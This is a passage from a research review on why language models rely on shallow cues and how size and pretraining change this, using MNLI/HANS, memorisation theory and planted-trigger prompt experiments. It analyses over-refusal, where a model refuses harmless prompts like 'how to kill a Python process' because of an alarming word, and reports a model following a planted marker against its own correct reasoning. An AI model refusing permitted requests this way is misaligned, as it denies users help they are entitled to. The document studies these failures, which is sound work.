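The evidence is indirect, though, because improbable Wikipedia sentences differ from counterexamples in MNLI, and the experiment didn't test whether changing a model's skill with rare text changes its HANS score. Perplexity also exaggerates the contrast, since it cannot go below 1 and a model at 2.5 has little room to improve. In terms of the logarithm of perplexity, which is what training reduces, the larger model's advantage is roughly 4% against 7% for BERT and 10% against 15% for RoBERTa. The smallest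 BERT models don't show the contrast: going from 4 to 11 million parameters cut perplexity by nearly 60% on both kinds of sentence.

### Size without pretraining

If the advantage comes from pretraining, making a model larger without pretraining it should help much less. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested this by fine-tuning pretrained and randomly initialized BERT models of many widths and depths on MNLI for 20 epochs. The spurious cue was negation in the hypothesis, and the worst group was entailment pairs with a negation word, which made up 1,483 of about 205,000 training pairs.

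Worst-group error fell as the pretrained models grew, but size made almost no difference for models trained from scratch. Image classifiers gave a similar result on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, where the background is the cue. The largest pretrained model had a worst-group error about 18% lower than the smallest, while models trained from scratch again did not improve with size. But on two tasks with photographs of celebrities, size did not help even the pretrained models.

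So pretraining appears to be necessary for size to help, but it isn't always enough. Pham and colleagues note that a training method that uses group labels can improve worst-group accuracy more than ordinary training does. On MNLI, Sagawa and colleagues' version of that method had reached 77.7% worst-group accuracy, against 67.5% for Pham and colleagues' ordinary training. Theory is needed to explain why size can help, have no effect or even hurt.

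### Unequal classes can hide or reverse the effect

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that the effect of model size depends on whether a dataset has about as many examples of each label, as MNLI does but many real datasets don't. They fine-tuned five sizes of BERT on MNLI and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic. In CivilComments the cue is a mention of a group, such as women, Muslims or Black people, because toxic comments mention such groups more often. A harmless comment that mentions one is a counterexample, like a harmless request that contains an alarming word.

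CivilComments has almost eight non-toxic comments for each toxic one. When this imbalance was left uncorrected or was corrected unsuitably, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as the models grew. With a suitable correction, larger models generally did better, though worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell slightly once models were large enough to fit every training example. On MNLI, which needs no correction and which BERT never fitted completely, larger models did much better.

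One explanation is that worst-group error on unbalanced data partly measures the effect of class imbalance, not just reliance on the cue. A model trained on mostly non-toxic comments can do badly on toxic ones just because they are rare, whatever words they contain. Balancing the classes removes much of that effect and leaves the differences between groups within a class.

The method of balancing classes also matters. LaBonte and colleagues compared discarding examples of the common class with showing the rare class more often. On CivilComments, showing the rare class more often made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training, probably because the model memorised the few repeated examples. Longer training helped on HANS, so advice to train for longer doesn't apply to every dataset. Combining the two methods gave the best worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, 77.6%.

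### Up to 30 billion parameters

All the language models in these comparisons of size had fewer than 400 million parameters. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, which Meta had pretrained on the same data. They fine-tuned each model on only 16 examples from MNLI (without the neutral pairs) or from RTE, a smaller inference dataset. They repeated this with ten different samples and tested on the shared-words part of HANS.

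Average accuracy on HANS increased with model size, but not steadily. Models with up to 2.7 billion parameters scored within three points of the smallest model. Those with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 10 to 14 points higher than the smallest, but the one with 30 billion scored only 7 to 9 points higher. Results were similar for Pythia, another family whose models share their pretraining data. After fine-tuning on RTE, the Pythia model with 12 billion parameters averaged about 9 points more than the one with 410 million.

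These averages are for models chosen by their accuracy on ordinary examples. Fine-tuning produces a series of saved versions, and when Mosbach and colleagues instead picked the version that did best on HANS, smaller models looked much better. Seven of the ten runs with 2.7 billion parameters then did at least as well on HANS as on RTE. Some saved versions of mid-sized models had apparently learned a good rule, but ordinary test scores could not identify them. Fifty HANS examples were enough to find them, but this method only helps a developer who already knows which cue to test for.

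Fine-tuning on more examples, up to 128, raised HANS accuracy for the larger models but not for the smallest. Utama and colleagues had found that more examples made RoBERTa large rely more on lexical overlap. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the size of RoBERTa large, which has about 350 million parameters.

This result is hard to explain by learning from counterexamples, because at MNLI's usual rate very few samples of 16 pairs would contain even one full-overlap counterexample. The larger models that did well on HANS must have got most of that ability from pretraining. But 16 pairs also contain very little evidence for the shortcut. The experiment shows that large models can avoid the shortcut after light fine-tuning, but it doesn't test whether they would still avoid it after hundreds of thousands of examples that favour it.

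The paraphrase detection results don't reveal whether larger models rely less on the cue in PAWS, because most of the models hadn't learned the task. After fine-tuning on 16 QQP examples, only 10 of the 70 models did better on QQP itself than always choosing the more common label.

### Differences between training runs

Random variation makes all these comparisons less certain. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* reports 100 runs that fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT base on MNLI for three epochs. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the misleading word-overlap cases in HANS, it ranged from 5% to 55%, averaging 28% with a standard deviation of 12 points. On pairs that only swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

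With only one run of each, either of two equally good models could therefore look far better than the other. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the average of six runs has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 7. Medians, which Bandel and colleagues used, are somewhat noisier. Their early RoBERTa models differed by 72 points on the misleading cases, which chance can't plausibly explain. The 24-point difference between the early BERT models is probably real too, but a difference of 5 or 10 points would not be convincing.

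The runs also seem to fall into two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that one group of these same 100 models used sentence structure with some success, while the other treated sentences roughly as unordered collections of words. The two groups are in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model can therefore produce either kind of solution, and a larger model or more pretraining may help partly by making the better kind more likely.

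Larger models may need more fine-tuning runs than smaller ones because their results can vary more. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT base and BERT large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for base and 2.24 for large. These are ordinary test scores, so the pattern may differ on challenge sets. Large models are often the ones of most interest, but they cost more to train, so researchers often run them fewer times and their results are the least certain.

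### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent small models were pretrained on far more text than RoBERTa, but a strong enough cue still misleads them. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with 1 billion parameters, to tell positive from negative film reviews. In a chosen share of the training examples, Singh put negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. Without this cue in training, Llama classified 93.2% of normal reviews correctly and Gemma 91.8%. With the cue in 99% of 2,000 training examples, their accuracy fell to 49.0% and 60.2%.

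Capitalization was also the hardest cue for Warstadt and colleagues' models to overcome, so it may be unusually strong. Word overlap had a smaller effect. Singh built training sets from MNLI in which above-average overlap matched the entailment label in up to 99% of pairs. The models then scored 94 to 96% where the cue held but still scored 81 to 82% on a balanced set. Singh did not vary model size, so the experiment shows only that heavy pretraining doesn't prevent shortcuts. The results also need replication, because a correction method proposed in the paper improved accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in four separate comparisons, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

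Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, varied model size in an experiment where the cue was already in the pretraining data. They invented 20,000 people with six facts each, such as birth city and employer, and set how strongly surnames predicted those facts. At a strength of 0.9, for example, a person's surname determined the fact 90% of the time, and the fact was random otherwise. They pretrained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on texts describing half of these people. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about people in those texts and to reply "I don't know" about anyone else.

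As the surname cue got stronger, Wang and colleagues' models recalled fewer facts about people they had learned about and less often answered that they didn't know when asked about other people. The effect was as large in larger models as in smaller ones. This matches Pham and colleagues' result for models trained from scratch, because Wang and colleagues' models had no broad pretraining either, only texts about invented people in which the cue appeared throughout. The cue was also partly legitimate, since guesses based on surnames will often be right if surnames predict facts about unfamiliar people equally well. The experiment is therefore better evidence about size alone than about the combination of size and varied pretraining text that most chat models have.

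## Theory of when a larger model uses the cue and when it uses the meaning

In the experiments so far, pretrained models usually relied less on word overlap as they grew, but models trained from scratch did not. Larger models also sometimes did worse on unbalanced data. Two lines of theory explain much of this pattern. The first is based on how many training examples a model would have to memorise if it followed the cue or if it followed the meaning, and the second is based on how hard each of these rules is to learn.

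### How a larger model can do worse

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies models that are more than large enough to fit every training example. One task is to tell from a photograph whether a celebrity is blonde. The cue is gender, because few of the blonde people in the data are men. The paper reweights the training loss, dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the data so that rare groups count as much as common ones.

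The smallest model had a worst-group error of 25.6% on new photographs. As the models grew, their training error fell to zero, but their worst-group error on new photographs rose above 60%, even though their average error improved. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model too small to fit all the training data. Models that did fit all of it had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. The large models had memorised the counterexamples using details that don't help with new ones.

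Sagawa and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data with 3,000 training examples. Each example has a label *y* and a cue *a*, both either +1 or −1. The majority fraction, the share of examples in which the two agree, was 0.9, which left 300 counterexamples. The model sees *y* and *a* only through 100 core features, each equal to *y* plus random noise, and 100 spurious features, each equal to *a* plus random noise. The spurious-core information ratio, the variance of the core noise divided by the variance of the spurious noise, was 100/1 = 100, so the cue was much easier to read than the label.

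The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, again from a model too small to fit all the training data, while large models levelled off at about 55%. Whether size hurt depended on both the majority fraction and the information ratio. With balanced groups (a majority fraction of 0.5), large models had a lower worst-group error than all the small ones. Larger size also stopped increasing this error when the information ratio was low enough.

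Sagawa and colleagues explain this by a tendency to memorise as little as possible. A large model can reach zero training error with either rule if it memorises the examples the rule gets wrong, and training tends to find the solution with fewer of these exceptions. Their settings allow a rough count of the exceptions. Averaging the 100 core features gives *y* plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so even the best prediction from them is wrong about 16% of the time, or on about 476 of the 3,000 examples. The spurious features identify the cue almost perfectly, so the cue rule is wrong only on the 300 counterexamples. If the data were balanced, the cue rule would be wrong on 1,500 examples, while the core rule would still be wrong on about 476.

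They also proved a version of this for a linear model, whose inputs are one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. The model memorises an example by putting weight on that example's own noise, which barely affects its other predictions. When many solutions fit the data, training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, ‖*w*‖². The proof compares two kinds of solution:

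- Some solution that uses the cue and ignores the core feature has ‖*w*‖² ≤ *c*₁ + *c*₂*n*₋/σ².
- Every solution that uses the core feature and ignores the cue has ‖*w*‖² ≥ *c*₃*n*/σ².

Here *n*₋ is the number of counterexamples, *n* is the number of training examples, σ² is the size of the noise and the *c*'s are positive constants. The penalty for using the cue grows only with the number of counterexamples, while the penalty for using the core feature grows with the size of the whole training set. If counterexamples are rare enough, the model uses the cue. The theorem gives a worst-group error of at least two thirds for a large enough model, and less than a quarter for one with no noise features. It requires at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples to follow the cue, a much more extreme imbalance than in the simulation.

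*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) supports the memorisation account. It reports that a small portion of a network's neurons does the memorising, and that interfering with them greatly reduced accuracy on counterexamples but hardly affected other examples. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) shows that error on the minority group can peak at different model sizes, depending on the number of features relative to training examples, so the harm need not grow steadily with size.

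### A worked example with refusals

The same count applies to refusals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety training set contains 1,000 prompts with an alarming word, 990 harmful and 10 harmless. A model can refuse every prompt with the word, or it can judge the user's intent with some error rate. The table assumes that this rate is the same for harmful and harmless prompts.

| Rule | Exceptions to memorise | Accuracy on new prompts of this kind | New harmless prompts refused |
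|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the word appears | 10 | 99% | 100% |
| Judge intent, 3% error | 30 | 97% | 3% |
| Judge intent, 0.3% error | 3 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

If a share *q* of *n* prompts are counterexamples and the model misjudges intent at a rate *e*, the word rule leaves *nq* exceptions and the intent rule leaves *ne*. The intent rule therefore leaves fewer exceptions when *e* is below *q*, which is 1% here. A more capable model can reach that point by reducing *e*, or a developer can raise *q*. With 50 harmless prompts in the 1,000, *q* would be 5%, and the model with 3% error would do better to judge intent.

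Under this account, a model could get better at judging intent for a long time without any visible change in its refusals. If its error in judging intent fell from 20% to 2%, it would still follow the word rule and refuse every harmless prompt of this kind. At just under 1% error, it would switch to the intent rule, and its over-refusal rate would drop to about 1%. Ordinary test accuracy would do little to reveal the over-refusal, since the word rule scores two points higher than an intent rule with 3% error.

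Wrong labels can prevent the switch altogether. If annotators had marked six of the ten harmless prompts as ones to refuse, the word rule would have only four exceptions. A perfect judge of intent would have six, so no improvement in capability would make intent the cheaper rule. (Random labelling errors matter less because they add about equally to both counts.)

The count also assumes that both rules are equally easy to learn. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives a case where they are not. The core feature always predicted the label, while the cue agreed with it only 90% of the time. But the cue was on a larger scale, so the model learned it faster. When examples had no individual noise, the model started with the cue and later moved to the core feature, because it had no other way to fit the counterexamples, where the cue and label disagreed. With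 such noise, it memorised the counterexamples and never moved. By the count alone, it should have used the core feature. But it had already fitted most of the data with the cue, and once it had memorised the rest, there was no training error left to move it towards the core feature.

### Why size helps pretrained models

Sagawa and colleagues' result is compatible with the finding that larger pretrained models often do better. Their large models did worse than their small ones only under reweighted training. Without reweighting, worst-group error was above 50% at every size on the celebrity photographs and about 44% on Waterbirds. The larger models had mainly lost the benefit of reweighting, which has little effect once a model fits every training example. In the linear case, weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution. Pham and colleagues trained without reweighting and found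 that larger size did not hurt pretrained models and often helped them.

Sagawa and colleagues' larger models were also no better pretrained than the smaller ones. On Waterbirds, every model used the same fixed features from a pretrained network, and larger models only used more random combinations of those features. On the celebrity photographs, the models learned their features from the task itself. In terms of the worked example, size increased the capacity to memorise but did little to reduce *e*. Pretraining a larger language model on more text usually increases both capacity and skill.

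Experiments on image models support this role for pretraining. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of a network on balanced data, to test how well the correct answer can be predicted from the network's existing features. This raised the worst-group accuracy of a network trained normally on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 91.1%. The network had already learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background. A similar network with no earlier training on Waterbirds reached 88.2% after the same retraining, and a stronger one with more pretraining reached 94%. The stronger network had an advantage because its pretraining data included many of the same kinds of bird.

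Izmailov and colleagues also found that training methods designed for the worst group mostly improved the last layer, while the choice of model and pretraining strongly affected the features. Their tests on MNLI gave similar results.

Sagawa and colleagues also made size helpful by changing the data. They discarded examples until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the celebrity photographs. A large model trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model, and the two had about the same average error. The count predicts this improvement, since balancing the groups removes the cue's advantage. But balancing requires knowing the cue in advance and labelling examples by it.

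### Extractability and evidence

The memorisation argument explains little about why one rule is easier to learn than another. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that whether a fine-tuned model uses the feature that determines the label or a rival cue depends on two things. The first is extractability, or how easily the feature can be read off the pretrained model's representations compared with the cue. The second is the evidence against the cue, measured as the share of training examples in which the cue appears without the feature.

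They measured extractability by minimum description length, a method that Voita and Titov (2020) had introduced in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* for studying what representations contain. In this method, a sender and a receiver both have a set of sentences, but only the sender knows which ones have the feature. The sender transmits these labels in blocks. Before each block, both sides train the same classifier on the labels sent so far. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit when *p* = 0.5 and about 0.014 bits when *p* = 0.99. The description length is the total number of bits sent. An easily extracted feature has a short description length because the classifier soon predicts most labels correctly.

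Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of the number 2 as the cue. The cue's description length was about 370 bits for 200,000 sequences. When the correct rule was whether the sequence contained a 1, which had a description length of 290 bits, the network ignored the cue with counterexamples in only 0.1% of the data. When the rule was whether the first and last numbers matched, its description length was nearly 400,000 bits, and the network kept relying on the cue even with many counterexamples.

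They then fine-tuned pretrained language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 combinations of a grammatical rule and a cue. Some cues were single words. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, while "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" isn't, although both contain a negation. A model can learn where the negation has to be or just check that there is one.

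For each combination, they divided the cue's description length by the grammatical feature's, so a higher ratio means the grammatical feature is easier to extract relative to the cue. They compared this ratio with the model's average test score across training sets with different shares of counterexamples. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5. It was 0.14 for an older type of network with pretrained word vectors. That network usually needed counterexamples to make up half the training data, whatever the ratio. When the grammatical feature was easier to extract than the cue, the pretrained models learned it even with no counterexamples.

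Some of this agreement is expected. Lovering and colleagues measured the grammatical feature's description length by training the model to separate counterexamples from examples where the cue and feature appear together, which is much of what the task itself requires. They also note that they did not show that extractability causes the model to use a feature. They could have tested this by making a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning and checking whether the model then used it more.

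How easily a cue can be extracted from a model after training is a poor guide to whether the model uses it, as the title of *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) suggests. That paper measured the description lengths of word overlap and negation cues in models trained to avoid them. A model can apparently stop using a cue while still representing it clearly, so Lovering and colleagues' measure is best read as a prediction made before fine-tuning.

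### Combining the two accounts

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put ease of learning and number of exceptions into one formula. The total cost of a rule is *L* + *ND*, where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of training examples and *D* is the average number of bits per example needed to give the labels once the rule is known. The cue has a smaller *L*, and the meaning has a smaller *D* if the model can read it well. The meaning becomes cheaper when

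*N* > (*L*(meaning) − *L*(cue)) / (*D*(cue) − *D*(meaning)).

In the worked example, the word rule is wrong 1% of the time, and encoding its errors takes about 0.081 bits per prompt. The intent rule is wrong 0.3% of the time, which takes about 0.029 bits per prompt. If the intent rule took 500 more bits to describe, its total description, including errors, would become shorter only after about 9,700 prompts, even though it makes fewer errors from the start. If pretraining had cut those 500 extra bits to 50, about 970 prompts would be enough.

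Marty and colleagues tested the formula on coloured pictures of handwritten digits, where the label depended on the digit and the cue was the colour. Across their experiments, the amount of data at which networks switched features correlated with the predicted amount at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the formula predicts a sudden change. The researchers used networks with random starting weights, so they did not test their suggestion that pretraining shortens the description of the better rule.

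More data did not always help. In a second experiment, the pictures carried small watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did, but only within the training data. The networks used the digit at first, because there were many watermark patterns to learn, but switched to the watermarks once they had enough data. Even when more training examples reduce reliance on a simple cue, adding still more can lead a network to rely on a complicated one.

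### Predictions for scale

The theories predict that scale helps when it makes meaning easier to read relative to the cue. This is plausible for single-word cues, because even a small model can detect the word "kill" almost perfectly, so further pretraining can improve its reading of intent much more than its detection of the cue. The evidence on description lengths supports the prediction less clearly. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) measured description lengths for linguistic features in models with different amounts of pretraining. The part that reflects prediction errors fell steadily with more text, but the part that reflects the effort of learning the feature did not fall consistently across tasks.

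A model should also need a larger share of counterexamples when the meaning is harder to read. This fits the fact that models have improved faster on HANS than on PAWS, and Warstadt and colleagues' finding that models with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples. With no counterexamples, the cue rule has no exceptions, so reading the meaning more accurately cannot give the meaning an advantage over the cue. A model will then use the meaning only if it is about as easy to extract as the cue.

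Size alone does not seem to overcome a large difference in how easy two features are to learn. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues (2020) in which each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. Either half was enough to determine the label. Networks of every size they trained used only the digit.

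For refusals, the theory predicts that a more capable model needs fewer harmless prompts with alarming words in its safety data, but still usually needs some. Several assumptions behind this prediction fail for large language models, and these failures don't all bias the prediction in the same direction.

Sagawa and colleagues' argument applies only to models that fit every training example, and BERT never did on MNLI. LaBonte and colleagues found that increasing model size improved worst-group accuracy by up to 40 points in models that had not fitted all their training data, and up to 12 in models that had. A chat model that sees its safety data only a few times may not memorise all the exceptions either, and training on the remaining errors would keep moving it towards a better rule.

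In the linear proof, memorising one exception has almost no effect on other examples. But a language model that learns to answer "How do I kill a Python process?" probably also gets better at answering a question about killing a background job on a server. The same number of counterexamples would then have a larger effect than in the proof, especially if pretraining has already taught the model that the two questions are similar.

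The theories also assume one cue, one correct feature and a fixed label for each example. Safety data contain many alarming words and phrases, and removing the advantage of one may leave the others. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own answers. Extractability needs to be tested separately in that setting. The memorisation argument does not apply to in-context learning, because the model's weights do not change and so cannot store the exceptions.

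## Experiments that plant a misleading cue in the prompt

A model's training affects how it picks up shortcuts from a prompt. To test whether a model relies on such shortcuts, researchers plant a cue in the prompt's worked examples and then ask a question where the cue points to the wrong answer. From the best-known experiment of this kind, Tang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that larger models rely on shortcuts more, which seems to contradict most of the fine-tuning studies.

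### A trigger in the worked examples

The researchers gave each model four labelled reviews, followed by a new review to label as positive or negative. They chose one label, say "positive", and added a trigger to the end of every example review with that label. They then added the same trigger to test reviews whose correct label was "negative". A model that relies on the trigger wrongly answers "positive". They measured how far accuracy fell from its level when neither the examples nor the test reviews contained the trigger.

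One trigger was a single word, and the other was the sentence "This is a shortcut." The paper gives the word as "water" in one place and "movie" in another. The discrepancy matters a little because "movie" is common in film reviews. Adding triggers only to the prompt changed accuracy by at most 6.4 points, and adding them only to the test reviews changed it by less than 4. Larger drops in accuracy therefore come from adding triggers to both.

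The table gives results in percent for SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and CR (product reviews). GPT-2 base has 124 million parameters and GPT-2 large has 774 million.

| Model | SST-2, no trigger | Fall, word | Fall, sentence | CR, no trigger | Fall, word | Fall, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 50.2 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 52.4 | 2.0 | 42.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 63.3 | 51.1 | 48.1 | 60.0 | 8.6 | 49.7 |
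| OPT 1.3B | 90.1 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 90.1 | 7.8 | 49.8 |
| OPT 2.7B | 86.1 | 0.8 | 27.4 | 89.3 | 3.8 | 58.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 93.5 | 8.5 | 23.6 | 89.0 | 5.4 | 49.2 |
| OPT 13B | 96.0 | 20.6 | 33.7 | 92.3 | 24.4 | 34.6 |

GPT-2 large got 12% of the SST-2 reviews right with the word trigger. Random guessing would get 50%, so the model must have followed the trigger most of the time.

### Whether larger models fall further

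GPT-2 base scored about 50% on SST-2 without a trigger, so it had no accuracy above chance to lose. Its fall of 0.2 points shows that it used neither the meaning of the reviews nor the trigger word. The large contrast between the two GPT-2 models is therefore not evidence that the base model resists shortcuts.

A model whose accuracy is at chance can still fall below it if it starts following the trigger, as GPT-2 base did on the product reviews. With the sentence trigger, its accuracy dropped to 9.9%, almost the same as GPT-2 large's 10.4%. GPT-2 large lost seven more points only because it started from a higher score.

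How far a model's accuracy falls depends on its starting accuracy as well as on how often it follows the trigger. Suppose a model has accuracy *A* without triggers, follows the trigger to a wrong answer on a share *t* of the test items, and answers the rest as well as before. Its accuracy falls by *tA*, to (1 − *t*)*A*, so if two models follow the trigger equally often, the one with the higher starting accuracy loses more. Dividing each fall by the starting accuracy gives a rough estimate of *t*. For the sentence trigger on product reviews, the estimate is 81% for GPT-2 base and 83% for GPT-2 large.

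The OPT models are a better test because all of them could do the task. The correction changes little here, since they started at similar levels. Averaged over SST-2, CR, a second set of film reviews and a set of offensive social-media posts, the word trigger lowered the four models' scores by 8.8, 5.4, 9.4 and 18.9 points, from smallest to largest. The sentence trigger lowered them by 29.6, 30.9, 29.5 and 32.9 points. Neither trigger shows a trend between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. OPT 13B stands out with the word trigger. With the sentence trigger, it fell most on three of the datasets but least on CR, the product reviews. The evidence for the claim within this family therefore comes mostly from one model, and the paper gives no error bars for it.

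Comparing the two families suggests the opposite. The OPT models are all larger than GPT-2 large, yet they all fell less than it did on both sets of film reviews, with both triggers. The families differ in more than size, so this isn't good evidence that size helps, but it shows how much the answer depends on which models one compares.

Tang and colleagues also tested information extraction, where the model copies a piece of text such as a film director's name. They put a trigger on each side of the director's name in the worked examples, and around an actor's name in the test question. Their results mostly show the reverse of the earlier trend, although they describe the trend as the same. Accuracy fell less for OPT 13B than for OPT 1.3B in all four comparisons (two datasets with two triggers each). For directors' names with a word trigger, it fell by 15.6 points for OPT 1.3B and 6.6 points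 for OPT 13B. All the OPT models scored between 81% and 83% on that task without triggers, so differences in starting accuracy can't explain the smaller drop.

### When a still larger model recovers

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest that collected tasks that larger models did worse on. One of them, Hindsight Neglect, shows how a trend can reverse at larger sizes. It asks whether someone made the right decision in taking a bet. The prompt contains ten solved examples, and in each one the person wins if the odds were good and loses if they were bad, so judging by the odds and judging by the outcome give the same answer. The two rules give different answers in the test question, where someone takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and happens to win.

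Small models guessed. Larger ones learned to judge by the outcome and scored below chance, but GPT-4 did well. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same task on four sizes of PaLM, a Google model, and got these accuracies in percent:

| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| With one solved test item added | 53.0 | 21.3 | 62.5 | 84.1 |
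| With one solved item and its reasoning | 54.9 | 56.5 | 90.8 | 97.1 |

Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can follow neither rule, medium-sized ones can follow only the easy one, and the largest can ignore the easy rule and follow the intended one. They did not test this explanation directly. The smallest PaLM was also pretrained on only 40 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion for the others, so the first step in the table changes both model size and the amount of pretraining text.

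The second row adds what is in effect a counterexample, because outcome and odds disagree in every test item. The counterexample improved the 62-billion-parameter model by about 18 points and barely helped the 8-billion-parameter one, which fits the finding from fine-tuning that better models gain more from a single counterexample. Written-out reasoning helped both models far more.

In the planted-trigger experiment, cue-following rose between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, but 13 billion was the largest size tested. This rise is weak evidence about models a hundred times larger. The PaLM results would also have suggested that larger models are more easily misled if the runs had stopped at 8 billion parameters. Classifying sentiment is easier than judging bets, so the trend could reverse at a different size.

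### Whether following the cue is a mistake

Unlike MNLI, a prompt with a planted trigger usually contains no counterexamples, because the trigger appears with only one label. A model that follows the trigger has picked one of two rules that fit every example, the other being to judge sentiment. The words "positive" and "negative" hint that the user means sentiment, but only a reader who already knows about sentiment would find the hint decisive.

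Some newer models explain that they follow a misleading cue because the user seems to want them to. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes prompts in which a black square marks the correct option in several easy questions, then a possibly wrong option in the test question. In one response, a Gemini model worked out that option A was correct but concluded, "I need to select the option marked with the black square", because the examples suggested that the user wanted this. This response fails the test, although the model's guess about an odd request was reasonable.

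Other evidence fits this reading less well. In prompts with eight examples, Tang and colleagues found that a trigger in one example caused a larger fall than a trigger in four. A model that learned from the evidence should rely on the cue more when it appears in four examples. The result looks more like copying, where the model finds earlier text that ended the same way and repeats the label that followed it.

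In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples labelled only "0" or "1", in which a meaningful feature and a surface feature predicted the label equally well. They then tested the models on 1,200 items where the two features disagreed. They compared the original GPT-3 with text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They left out smaller models mainly because these often did no better than chance on tasks like inference.

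When the meaningful feature was sentiment and the cue was a word such as "food" or "nice", GPT-3 followed the cue on only 4.5% of the test items and text-davinci-002 on 2.2%. So a large model can ignore a single-word cue even when nothing in the prompt contradicts it. Tasks with pairs of texts were harder. The next table shows the percentage of items on which the models followed the cue with the plain prompt, with an instruction describing the intended task, and with counterexamples replacing half the examples. Random guessing would score 50%.

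| Task and cue | GPT-3, plain | Instruction | Counter-examples | text-davinci-002, plain | Instruction | Counter-examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, word overlap | 69.5 | 62.1 | 45.1 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 26.9 |
| Inference, negation word | 41.9 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 34.7 | 19.9 | 27.5 |
| Question answering, word overlap | 58.9 | 55.1 | 44.9 | 28.7 | 23.3 | 22.4 |

The instruction-trained model relied on the cue less than GPT-3 in every row, and instructions reduced its reliance further. Instructions helped GPT-3 much less. Counterexamples brought GPT-3 close to 50%, but it may only have stopped following overlap and begun answering at random. The two models also differ in pretraining data, so instruction training may not explain the whole difference.

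Instructions did not always override a strong preference. When Si and colleagues told text-davinci-002 to label reviews by whether they contained the word, it followed the instruction on only 31% of the items where word and sentiment disagreed. Ambiguity still affects much newer models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports that models with 30 and 235 billion parameters were both more accurate when the examples fit only one rule than when they fit several.

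Experiments that plant a cue in the prompt provide limited evidence about over-refusal. Someone who asks how to kill a Python process usually gives no worked examples, so if the model associates "kill" with refusing, it learned that association in training. A model that learns quickly from its prompt might therefore follow planted cues more often and still refuse fewer harmless requests.

### False statements and stray words

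Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, used simpler prompts without labelled examples. They put a short text in front of a factual question and measured how much it raised the model's score for a wrong answer mentioned in that text. For a token *t* (a word or part of one), the shift is

Δ(*t*) = logit(*t* | text) − logit(*t* | no text),

where a logit is the score that the model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. They fitted the average shift to a power law, *E*(*N*) = *aN*ᵇ, where *N* is the number of parameters. A negative exponent *b* means that the shift shrinks as models grow.

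The experiments used seven Cerebras-GPT models, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and six Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion. In the examples, the models have to name the capital of Germany.

| Text before the question | Example | *b*, Cerebras-GPT | *b*, Pythia | Shift, smallest to largest Cerebras-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −0.330 | −0.258 | 9.69 to 2.30 |
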